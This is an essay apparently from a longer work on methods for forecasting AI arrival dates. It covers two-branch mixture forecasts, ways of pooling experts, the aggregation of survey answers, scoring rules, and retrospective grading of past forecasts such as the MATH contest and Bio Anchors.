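The single curve makes 2037 about seven times as likely as she believes. The two forecasts differ after 2033 because the early branch gave only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of such a long wait. The wait practically rules out that branch and leaves her with the stall, in which arrival in the early 2030s was always unlikely. The bell curve has no separate branches, so she can only cut off the part before 2033 and scale up the rest, which is still near its peak.

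The bell curve also gives her no way to update on evidence about causes, because it contains only dates. Suppose a much larger model turns out to be hardly better than its predecessor, and she considers this result three times as likely in the stall branch as in the early one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the early branch falls from 50% to 25%. Her mean moves to 2041, and her chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 42% to 21%. Even a bell curve with the new mean and standard deviation would give only an 8% chance of arrival by 2030.

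Merging also loses the link between when AI arrives and what the world is like at the time. Suppose she gives today's leading AI company an 80% chance of still leading when the target is reached in the early branch, but only 20% in the stall. Overall, the company's chance is 50%. This figure and the merged dates are both correct, but a reader can't recover the link from them. A reader who multiplied them might conclude that there is a 21% chance of AI arriving by 2030 under today's leader, when her actual figure is 34%, and a 22% chance of it arriving after 2040 under the same leader, when her actual figure is 9%.

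### The case for smoothing

The gap between the humps is only as reliable as the estimates for each branch. She chose the standard deviations by judgement, and people often make such ranges too narrow. If the standard deviations should be 3 years for the early branch and 8 for the stall branch, the lowest point between the humps rises to about two-thirds of the height of the later peak. Two equally likely bell curves of the same width produce separate humps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

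She may also have left out a branch. Suppose there is a 20% probability that current methods slow down without stalling, and that this branch is centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 4 years. If the original branches get 40% each, the probability around 2037 rises from 0.7% to 2.5% per year. A bell curve matched to the new mixture would overstate the probability there by a factor of two, instead of seven. Someone who suspects that the list is missing several intermediate cases therefore has a good reason to raise the probability of the years between the original branches.

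Sometimes a forecast has two peaks only because of the forecasting method. Australian hydrologists merged a statistical model and a physical model of seasonal river flow by averaging their probabilities. *Model averaging methods to merge statistical and dynamic seasonal streamflow forecasts* reports that some of the merged forecasts were unrealistically wide or even had two peaks. Both models were estimating the same flow, so their disagreement was not evidence that the river would do one of two distinct things. The hydrologists also tried a method that averages out the disagreement.

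These are good reasons to widen the branches or add new ones, but they don't require her to discard the branches. A mixture of broad curves can have a single peak and still keep a separate probability for each cause, so she can revise the forecast when she learns that one cause has failed. I would smooth the dates within a branch freely, but merge branches only when they don't differ in any way that matters to the reader.

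### Pooling two forecasters

Now suppose each branch is a different person's forecast. One person is sure current methods will work and gives the early curve, while the other is sure progress will stall and gives the late one. An editor who trusts them equally wants to combine their forecasts into one.

She could average their probabilities for each date, which forecasters call a linear pool. This is the mixture formula again, with the weights now measuring her trust in each person. The result has the same two humps. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) interpret each weight as the probability that its curve is the true one.

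Alternatively, she could average their percentiles. The early forecaster's 10th percentile is late 2027 and the other's is late 2039, so the average is late 2033. Their 90th percentiles are early 2030 and early 2050, which average to early 2040. Her 80% range would therefore run from about 2034 to 2040. Neither forecaster expects AI to arrive in those years, and averaging their probabilities instead would put less than 6% on that range.

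A third method, the logarithmic pool, raises each curve to the power of its weight, multiplies the curves together and rescales the result. This favours dates that both people consider possible. The early forecaster's curve falls off much faster than the other's, so the combined forecast ends up close to her date.

| Method | Resulting curve | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival from 2034 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
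| Average the probabilities | Humps at 2029 and 2045 | 42% | 5% |
| Average the percentiles | Centre 2037, standard deviation 2.5 years | 0.3% | 77% |
| Multiply the curves | Centre 2030, standard deviation 1.4 years | 52% | 0.2% |

The editor's weights also have very different effects depending on which average she uses. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows this by gradually shifting the weight between two bell curves. Averaging probabilities makes one peak shrink as the other grows, while averaging percentiles gives a single peak that slides from one position to the other and changes width on the way. If the editor gives the early forecaster 70% of the weight, averaging percentiles gives a narrow peak near the end of 2033, with a standard deviation of 1.9 years, even though both forecasters reject that date.

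Averaging probabilities can give different results depending on whether people take account of new evidence before or after the editor pools their forecasts, a problem the statistician Albert Madansky pointed out in 1964. Statisticians call a method that avoids this "externally Bayesian", and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that averaging, known as the linear pool, does not qualify. It also cites a 1981 finding that the linear pool works badly when experts' estimates are far apart, as they were in early work on climate change.

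If the editor pools the two forecasters' original curves and AI has not arrived by 2033, her forecast gives a 0.2% chance that it arrives in the following year. If she instead asks both forecasters to revise their own curves in 2033 and then averages them equally, the chance is about 50%. This is because the early forecaster has only one branch, so she must put all her remaining probability in the months just ahead, which gives the next year a 99% chance. To avoid this, the editor has to reduce the early forecaster's weight because her prediction failed, just as Bayes' rule reduces the probability of a failed branch.

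### Which method has done better

Averaging percentiles has often worked well, despite the odd result for two branches. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* ("quantile" is the general term for a percentile), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the two methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They showed that both methods give the same mean, but that averaging percentiles always gives the narrower curve. Averaging percentiles also gave better forecasts, whether the curve from averaging probabilities was too wide or too narrow.

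A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Howerton and colleagues report that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters gives a well-calibrated curve only if their curves are all identical. Otherwise, the average tends to be too wide, which explains part of the advantage of averaging percentiles instead. For example, suppose two people agree on the route to AGI but have estimated its pace from separate data. One gives 2034 and the other 2038, both with a standard deviation of 3 years. Averaging their probabilities gives a standard deviation of 3.6 years, and averaging their percentiles gives 3. If their errors are independent, combining the two estimates should reduce the uncertainty, and the right standard deviation is about 2.1 years.

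Averaging percentiles also lets opposite errors cancel. If one economist always guesses inflation too high and another too low, the midpoint of their guesses is a sensible forecast. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites 2017 work by Busetti in which averaging percentiles did better than both other methods when the individual forecasts had large biases.

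The evidence from other fields is less favourable. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke examined 49 studies in which experts had given ranges for quantities that researchers could check. In 28 of them, averaged percentiles failed a standard test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. Averaged percentiles gave the most precise forecasts of those he compared, but they often gave the wrong values. In epidemic forecasting, Shandross and colleagues report that simple averages of probabilities tend to produce ranges that are too wide for forecasts a few weeks ahead. For longer-term predictions of COVID-19, where the individual models were more overconfident, the best method was to average probabilities after leaving out the most extreme ones.

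Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, conclude from the mixed results that people have to test whether averaging probabilities or averaging dates works better. They propose a compromise that averages the curves at an angle between vertical (probabilities) and horizontal (dates). Choosing the angle requires a record of past performance, which AI timelines mostly lack because almost none of the dates they forecast have arrived.

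Howerton and colleagues suggest a way to choose without a track record, which is to ask why the forecasts differ. If each forecast describes a different possible future, the differences are part of the uncertainty, and the combined forecast should keep them. If all the forecasts are imperfect measurements of the same thing, the differences are mostly noise and should cancel out. By this test, the success with inflation is weak support for averaging the percentiles of AI timelines. Economists forecasting next year's inflation mostly disagree about how high it will be, while the editor's two forecasters disagree about whether current methods will stop working.

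Each member of a panel could give a date range for every branch, assuming that branch is real, and a separate probability that it is real. The organiser could then average the percentiles within each branch and combine the branches with the mixture formula. If half the members put the early branch at 2028 and half at 2030, the average of 2029 is a reasonable compromise because it is a plausible date for that branch.

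### "This decade or bust"

The best-known argument for a lopsided AI timeline is about computing power. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in June 2025 that AGI would arrive "this decade or bust", explaining that "bust" meant a lower probability in each later year (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

Patel reasoned that recent progress had come from increasing the computation used to train the largest models more than fourfold each year. This growth cannot continue beyond about 2030 because chips, electricity or money would run short. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements. If AGI has not arrived by then, he expects the world to stay relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

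For example, suppose AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, if it hasn't arrived already, and a 3% chance in each year after that. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 48%, and the median arrival year is 2032. But if 2030 ends without AGI, the median jumps to 2053. Someone who had been told only "around 2032" would be surprised by that jump, even though the forecaster's estimates for each year had not changed.

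This curve has one early peak and a long tail. A second peak would require the yearly chance to rise again later, for example because researchers find a new method in the 2040s. The two-branch forecaster assumes such a rise in her stall branch, but the limits on computing power don't imply it. Those limits are much better evidence for the gap after her first peak than for the date of her second.

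The evidence in 2026 broadly supports Patel's timing. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, estimates that the computing power available for AI is still tripling each year and can keep doing so until at least 2028. Part of the earlier growth came from AI taking a larger share of existing resources, which can't go on for long. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already uses around half of its most advanced production capacity for AI. After one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Reinforcement learning, in which models improve by practising on problems, has similarly grown from a tiny part of training computation in 2024 to more than half.

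New chip factories need lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced kind. 80,000 Hours estimates that ASML, working at full capacity, might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also becomes 30% more efficient every year, total computing power grows by about 56% a year. Computing power now increases ninefold in two years, but at the slower rate the same increase would take about five years. Electricity could also become a limit, because a further tenfold increase in AI chip sales would require 40% or more of US electricity by 2030.

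Patel's argument is less convincing about how steeply the yearly chance will fall. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue is around $100 billion and growing more than fivefold a year. If it reached trillions, companies could pay several times more for electricity and finance many more chip factories. AI could also take over research as the supply of human researchers runs out. In that case, progress might continue or speed up after 2030, even if computing power grew more slowly.

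80,000 Hours describes three futures and gives them rough probabilities, assuming no major pause in development. It estimates a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years, and a 30% chance that it arrives later, but before 2036, after progress has begun to slow. The remaining 30% covers all other outcomes, including a long period in which AI automates clearly defined tasks but the world otherwise stays fairly normal. 80,000 Hours says these figures can move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

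If the fast case covers 2027 to 2029 and the medium case 2030 to 2035, the yearly chance of arrival, given that it hasn't happened yet, averages about 16% in the first period and 11% in the second. That decline is much gentler than a "bust". The curve also has no gap like the one between 2029 and 2045, because the medium case covers the early 2030s.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, gives another example in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. From 2028 onwards, these figures imply a nearly constant chance of about 6% for each year in which AGI hasn't yet arrived. Alexander mentions a shortage of computing power around 2028, but his percentiles don't show the yearly chance falling sharply after it.

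He also gives reasons for each part of the curve. Earlier dates would come from AI speeding up its own development, and later ones from the compute shortage or some weakness in current systems. One reason for dates beyond 2045 is that he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", a catch-all for possibilities he hasn't identified. Readers can therefore work out which part of the forecast a new development affects, although he hasn't given each cause a separate probability.

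### How the AI Impacts survey merges its answers

The most widely cited AI timelines combine the answers of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Sarma and colleagues cite two dates, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, from AI Impacts' survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* how they calculated these dates from answers collected in October 2023.

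Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a gamma curve, which has a single peak and a long right tail, to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's fitted probabilities for each year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

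The wording of the questions made a large difference to the forecasts. When asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents who named years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and those who gave probabilities gave a 50% chance within 34. The published curve combines the two groups. The question about occupations gave a date 69 years later than the one about tasks, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. In the newest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This 56-year gap was smaller than before but still far larger than the five-year change in the headline date.

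In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the method mattered. He found that the gamma curve often misrepresented individuals' answers, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. The fitting procedure gave a difference of a few percentage points the same small weight near 100% as near 50%.

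Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed. The forecast depended much more on how he combined the curves and the questions. His preferred version takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and gives tasks and occupations equal weight.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
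|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from combining the questions, since switching to his methods barely changes the 50% date for each question. Taking the median affects the early and late parts of the curve most, as the 80% date of 2843 illustrates. If a fifth of respondents consider the automation of all occupations practically impossible, the mean probability can't rise above 80% however certain everyone else is, whereas the median doesn't depend on how extreme those respondents are.

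That advantage becomes a weakness if the respondents expect different branches. Suppose 51 members of a panel of 100 give the early curve and 49 give the stall curve. The majority determines the median probability for each year, so the combined forecast is 2029 with a standard deviation of 1 year and omits the stall. If two members of the majority change their minds, the forecast moves to 2045. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated, but two groups who are each certain of a different branch can't both be well calibrated. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities for each year gives the same result as taking the median of the years for each probability.

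He also tried the geometric mean of odds, which is closely related to multiplying curves and gives more weight to extreme opinions. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1%. But many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result. To use the method, he first had to move extreme answers to a less extreme limit, and the choice of limit changed the forecast enormously.

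Respondents' beliefs could still have more than one peak, despite the finding that the type of curve barely matters. If the two-branch forecaster answered the survey in 2026, she would give about 2 years for a 10% chance, 6 years for 50% and 22 years for 90%. A gamma curve fitted to these answers would put more than a quarter of her probability between 2032 and 2037, where she puts about 1%. Adamczewski's flexible curves would match her three answers, but they also take a simple, smooth shape between them. The gap can't be inferred from her answers because none of the questions covers it.

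Differences between respondents are easier to see. Adamczewski found that one large group gave probabilities near zero for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, while another gave probabilities near 100%. This split could reflect two distinct branches, or it could come from people with narrow ranges and widely scattered dates. If respondents' medians were spread evenly from 2040 to 2120, each with a standard deviation of 3 years, nearly everyone would be close to 0% or 100% for 2080. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would have to check whether the dates form two groups.

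The original charts made this disagreement easy to miss. Their narrow 95% band around the average curve showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of the responses instead. For automation by 2048, that middle half ranges from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

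A future survey could find out whether the disagreement is about branches by asking respondents for the probability that current methods stall before reaching the target, then for a date range in each case. They would give five numbers instead of three (one probability and the two ends of each range). The two-branch forecaster could then report both humps in her forecast, and the analyst would know why there are two.

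## Checking forecasts against what happened

Most AI timelines can't be checked yet, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, prizes and revenue a year or two ahead, and many of those questions have been resolved. The results show how often forecasters were wrong, and sometimes why.

### Grading a range

A single range is hard to grade because an 80% range should miss one time in five, so checking a forecaster requires many ranges. If she publishes twenty 80% ranges, about sixteen should contain the outcome. If only eleven do, her ranges are probably too narrow, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 1% of the time. Five ranges give much less evidence, because even a well-calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of missing with at least two of them.

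Counting hits also ignores width. Someone could reach 80% by publishing sixteen ranges that run to the year 3000 and four that last a day. The interval score, where lower is better, prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the number of years by which the outcome falls outside the range. The two-branch forecaster's range of 2028 to 2048 scores 20 if AI arrives in 2029 and 40 if it arrives in 2050. It also scores 20 if AI arrives in 2037, a year she thought very unlikely.

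### Grading a probability curve

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a curve over dates, it is the logarithm of the curve's height at the actual date. Higher scores are better, and a difference of 1 between two forecasters means one gave the outcome 2.7 times as much probability as the other. A forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happened scores minus infinity, which is a practical reason to keep a residual.

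The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for being close. For every date *t*, it takes the forecast probability *F*(*t*) that AI has arrived by then and compares it with the truth, which is 0 before the actual date *y* and 1 afterwards. It then adds up the squared differences:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1{*t* ≥ *y*})² d*t*

The result is in years, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single year, it equals how many years off the forecast was. Under both scores, a forecaster expects to do best by stating the curve she believes.

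The table scores the two-branch forecast, with humps at 2029 and 2045, against the bell curve that has the same mean and spread.

| AI arrives in | Log score, two branches | Log score, bell curve | CRPS, two branches | CRPS, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | −1.6 | −3.5 | 3.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 2037 | −5.0 | −3.1 | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 2045 | −3.0 | −3.5 | 4.9 years | 4.8 years |

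The two-branch curve's log score is 1.9 points better than the bell curve's if AI arrives in 2029 and 1.9 points worse if it arrives in 2037. If AI arrives in 2045, the two-branch curve has the better log score but a slightly worse CRPS, because half of its probability lies sixteen years too early, while the bell curve's centre is only eight years too early. A reader who cares about being roughly right may therefore prefer the bell curve, even though it describes the forecaster's beliefs badly.

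The two-branch curve beats the bell curve by an average of about 0.76 points if her branches are correct, but loses by about 2.1 if the bell curve is correct, because it gives so little probability to the middle and to very early dates. On log score alone, she would need to be almost three-quarters sure of her branches to choose them over the bell curve. She can also combine them. If she gives the bell curve 20% of the weight and the two branches 80%, her gain in 2029 falls only from 1.9 to 1.7, while her loss in 2037 shrinks from 1.9 to 1.2.

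### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% for June 2022, but Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%.

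The forecasters expected 57.1% on the MMLU exam, and the best model reached 67.5%. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their 90% ranges, while the results on the other two tests, which covered images and video, fell inside. With four independent questions, a well-calibrated group would miss at least twice about 5% of the time. These questions were not independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU.

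The form of the forecast may have contributed. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a participant recalled that Hypermind had limited how wide a curve people could draw. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a forecast without that limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of that forecast for 2026, four years later.

Google published Minerva's result on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the outcome would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A grade based on a single date can depend heavily on the timing of one announcement.

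Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he did well on both. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

He had also published his reasons, so he could check them separately. He had listed several sources of improvement on MATH and thought they could plausibly add 14 points in total. The actual gain was about 18. Most of the sources on his list contributed, but he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data. He had also overlooked that the next record-holder might have less specialized training in mathematics than Minerva, as turned out to be the case. He could not have found either omission from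 his score alone, because the outcome was close to the middle of his curve.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a tournament on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants forecast individually, then tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four results in AI.

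| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the log scores are −3.8 for the superforecasters and −2.5 for the experts. Both groups had considered the result unlikely but possible. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, because they had not foreseen Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. AI passed their original 95th percentile by June 2023, a year early.

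The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

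Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even it did not clearly beat the trend formula. Both formulas are hard to beat in quiet periods, but neither could have predicted a jump.

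### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters were much closer in a survey about AI progress in 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
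| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents underestimated revenue mostly because they underestimated its growth rate. Many multiplied the starting figure by two or three, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that suggested dangerous abilities.

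Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later did about as well on the survey as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI suggests that test scores may not separate the two groups because people can agree on how fast scores will rise but disagree on how well those scores measure progress towards general AI.

LEAP, the expert panel that assigned probabilities to three worlds in 2030, has also made shorter-term forecasts. In late 2025 it forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, had reported that the best model solved none of them without external tools. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A few weeks later, after the survey had closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the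 forecast for 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was for the best score, and if five equally good models each took the test independently, the best would solve at least five about 22% of the time. The gain was probably real, but it may have been smaller than the jump in the score.

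In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average rate since 2019 but slower than recent progress. The published medians don't show how much probability the experts gave to a much higher figure.

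Forecasters have also overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. The same collection marks Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to grade.

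### Bio Anchors

The most influential AI timeline of the early 2020s had a much longer range. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report is nicknamed Bio Anchors because she used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation this would take.

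She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. She made six estimates of how much computation transformative AI would take with 2020 methods.

| Estimate | Comparison behind it | FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The learning a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
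| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra kept a residual of 10% for the chance that all six estimates were too low. The residual didn't cover the chance that they were all too high. Each figure in the table is the middle of a wide curve, and the curves overlap, so their mixture was a single broad hump with a median date in the early 2050s.

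Cotra converted an amount of computation into a date by estimating how fast companies would increase their spending, how fast chips would get cheaper and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Multiplying these rates gives the yearly growth in "effective" computation. John Crox later compared the forecast with data for 2020 to 2025. By his figures, Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, but actual growth was 10.7 times.

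In a simplified calculation, raising the growth rate from 3.6 to 10.7 times a year moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ to the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ requires growth by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹, which takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow as spending approached the limits of the economy.

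Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Correcting this rate alone would shorten the 21 years to about twelve and a half. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) traces her figure mainly to one study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since nobody could work on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old program was an easy task.

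Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this warning in a critique, which argued that the model seemed complex but depended on one or two guesses. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but that has mattered less than the estimate for algorithms, which he mentioned only in passing and which turned out to be wrong.

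Her curve was wide, but mostly because of uncertainty about how much computation would be needed. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, objected that she had used fixed numbers for important rates of progress when she should have given them probability curves. If she had thought growth of 3.6 and 10.7 times a year equally likely, the medium-horizon estimate alone would have given even odds between 2031 and 2041. Her model instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

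### Yudkowsky's objection, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in 2021. He saw no reason to think that the computation in brains or in evolution determines how much AI needs. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could not have built the aeroplanes of 1920 by extending existing designs. He thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

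Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates but mostly wrong about the reason, because AI has improved in the way Cotra described. He acknowledges one break around 2024, when models began to use much more computation while answering questions, but considers it too small to count as a new approach. Some readers disagreed. One noted that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had grown about a hundredfold, and concluded that much of the recent progress must have come from something Cotra's model didn't include. Others replied that using more computation to answer questions soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

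Yudkowsky complained that anyone could get the date they wanted from Cotra's model. Daniel Kokotajlo had put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. If the same method can give 2030 or 2050, Yudkowsky asked, why not admit that the intuition comes first? Kokotajlo replied that, as he remembered it, experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions.

Cotra's estimates of computation also relied on her judgment that the AI of 2020 was roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph observed that these comparisons hardly depend on the state of machine learning, so they would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, she could not have used them to determine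 how efficient AI was in 2020, and correcting the growth rate doesn't fix that.

Alexander argues for the method on the grounds that Crox's corrected numbers give 2030, which matches current opinion. That calculation used Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which adds a speed-up from AI improving itself and had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes another successor, which replaced the biological comparisons with measured relationships between computation and performance, used newer data and gave a median of 2036. These results show that newer numbers bring the date forward, but not that 2030 is right, because that date has only been checked against current opinion and not against what happened. If research stalls and transformative AI arrives in 2052, Cotra's curve will score better than most of those that replaced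 it.

Anyone can now check Cotra's forecast growth rates. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress and did not allow for longer training runs. These errors all pushed the forecast date in the same direction, so averaging six estimates of the computation needed could not cancel them.

### Sorting the misses by cause

The group forecasts and Bio Anchors together contain fourteen clear misses. Sorting them by cause requires some guesswork, because few forecasters published the possibilities they had considered.

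| Main cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| The outcome lay in a thin tail | Olympiad gold by July 2025 |
| A parameter was wrong | MMLU in 2022; MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in the tournament; Cybench; AI companies' revenue; public concern; the 80% time horizon; Bio Anchors |
| A branch was missing | MATH in 2022 |
| The measure failed | SWE-bench Verified; LiveCodeBench Pro; OpenAI's "persuasion" risk level |

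Nine of the fourteen are errors about pace. The forecasters knew that language models were improving or that revenue was growing, but chose the wrong rate. A wider curve would have helped with these errors, even without new branches.

MATH in 2022 is the best candidate for a missing branch. Minerva had extra training on technical text, worked through problems step by step, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. The MATH results available to forecasters in August 2021 apparently used neither of the last two techniques. The Olympiad result is harder to classify. Participants in 2022 gave the outcome a small probability, but few of them are likely to have listed the training methods that produced it.

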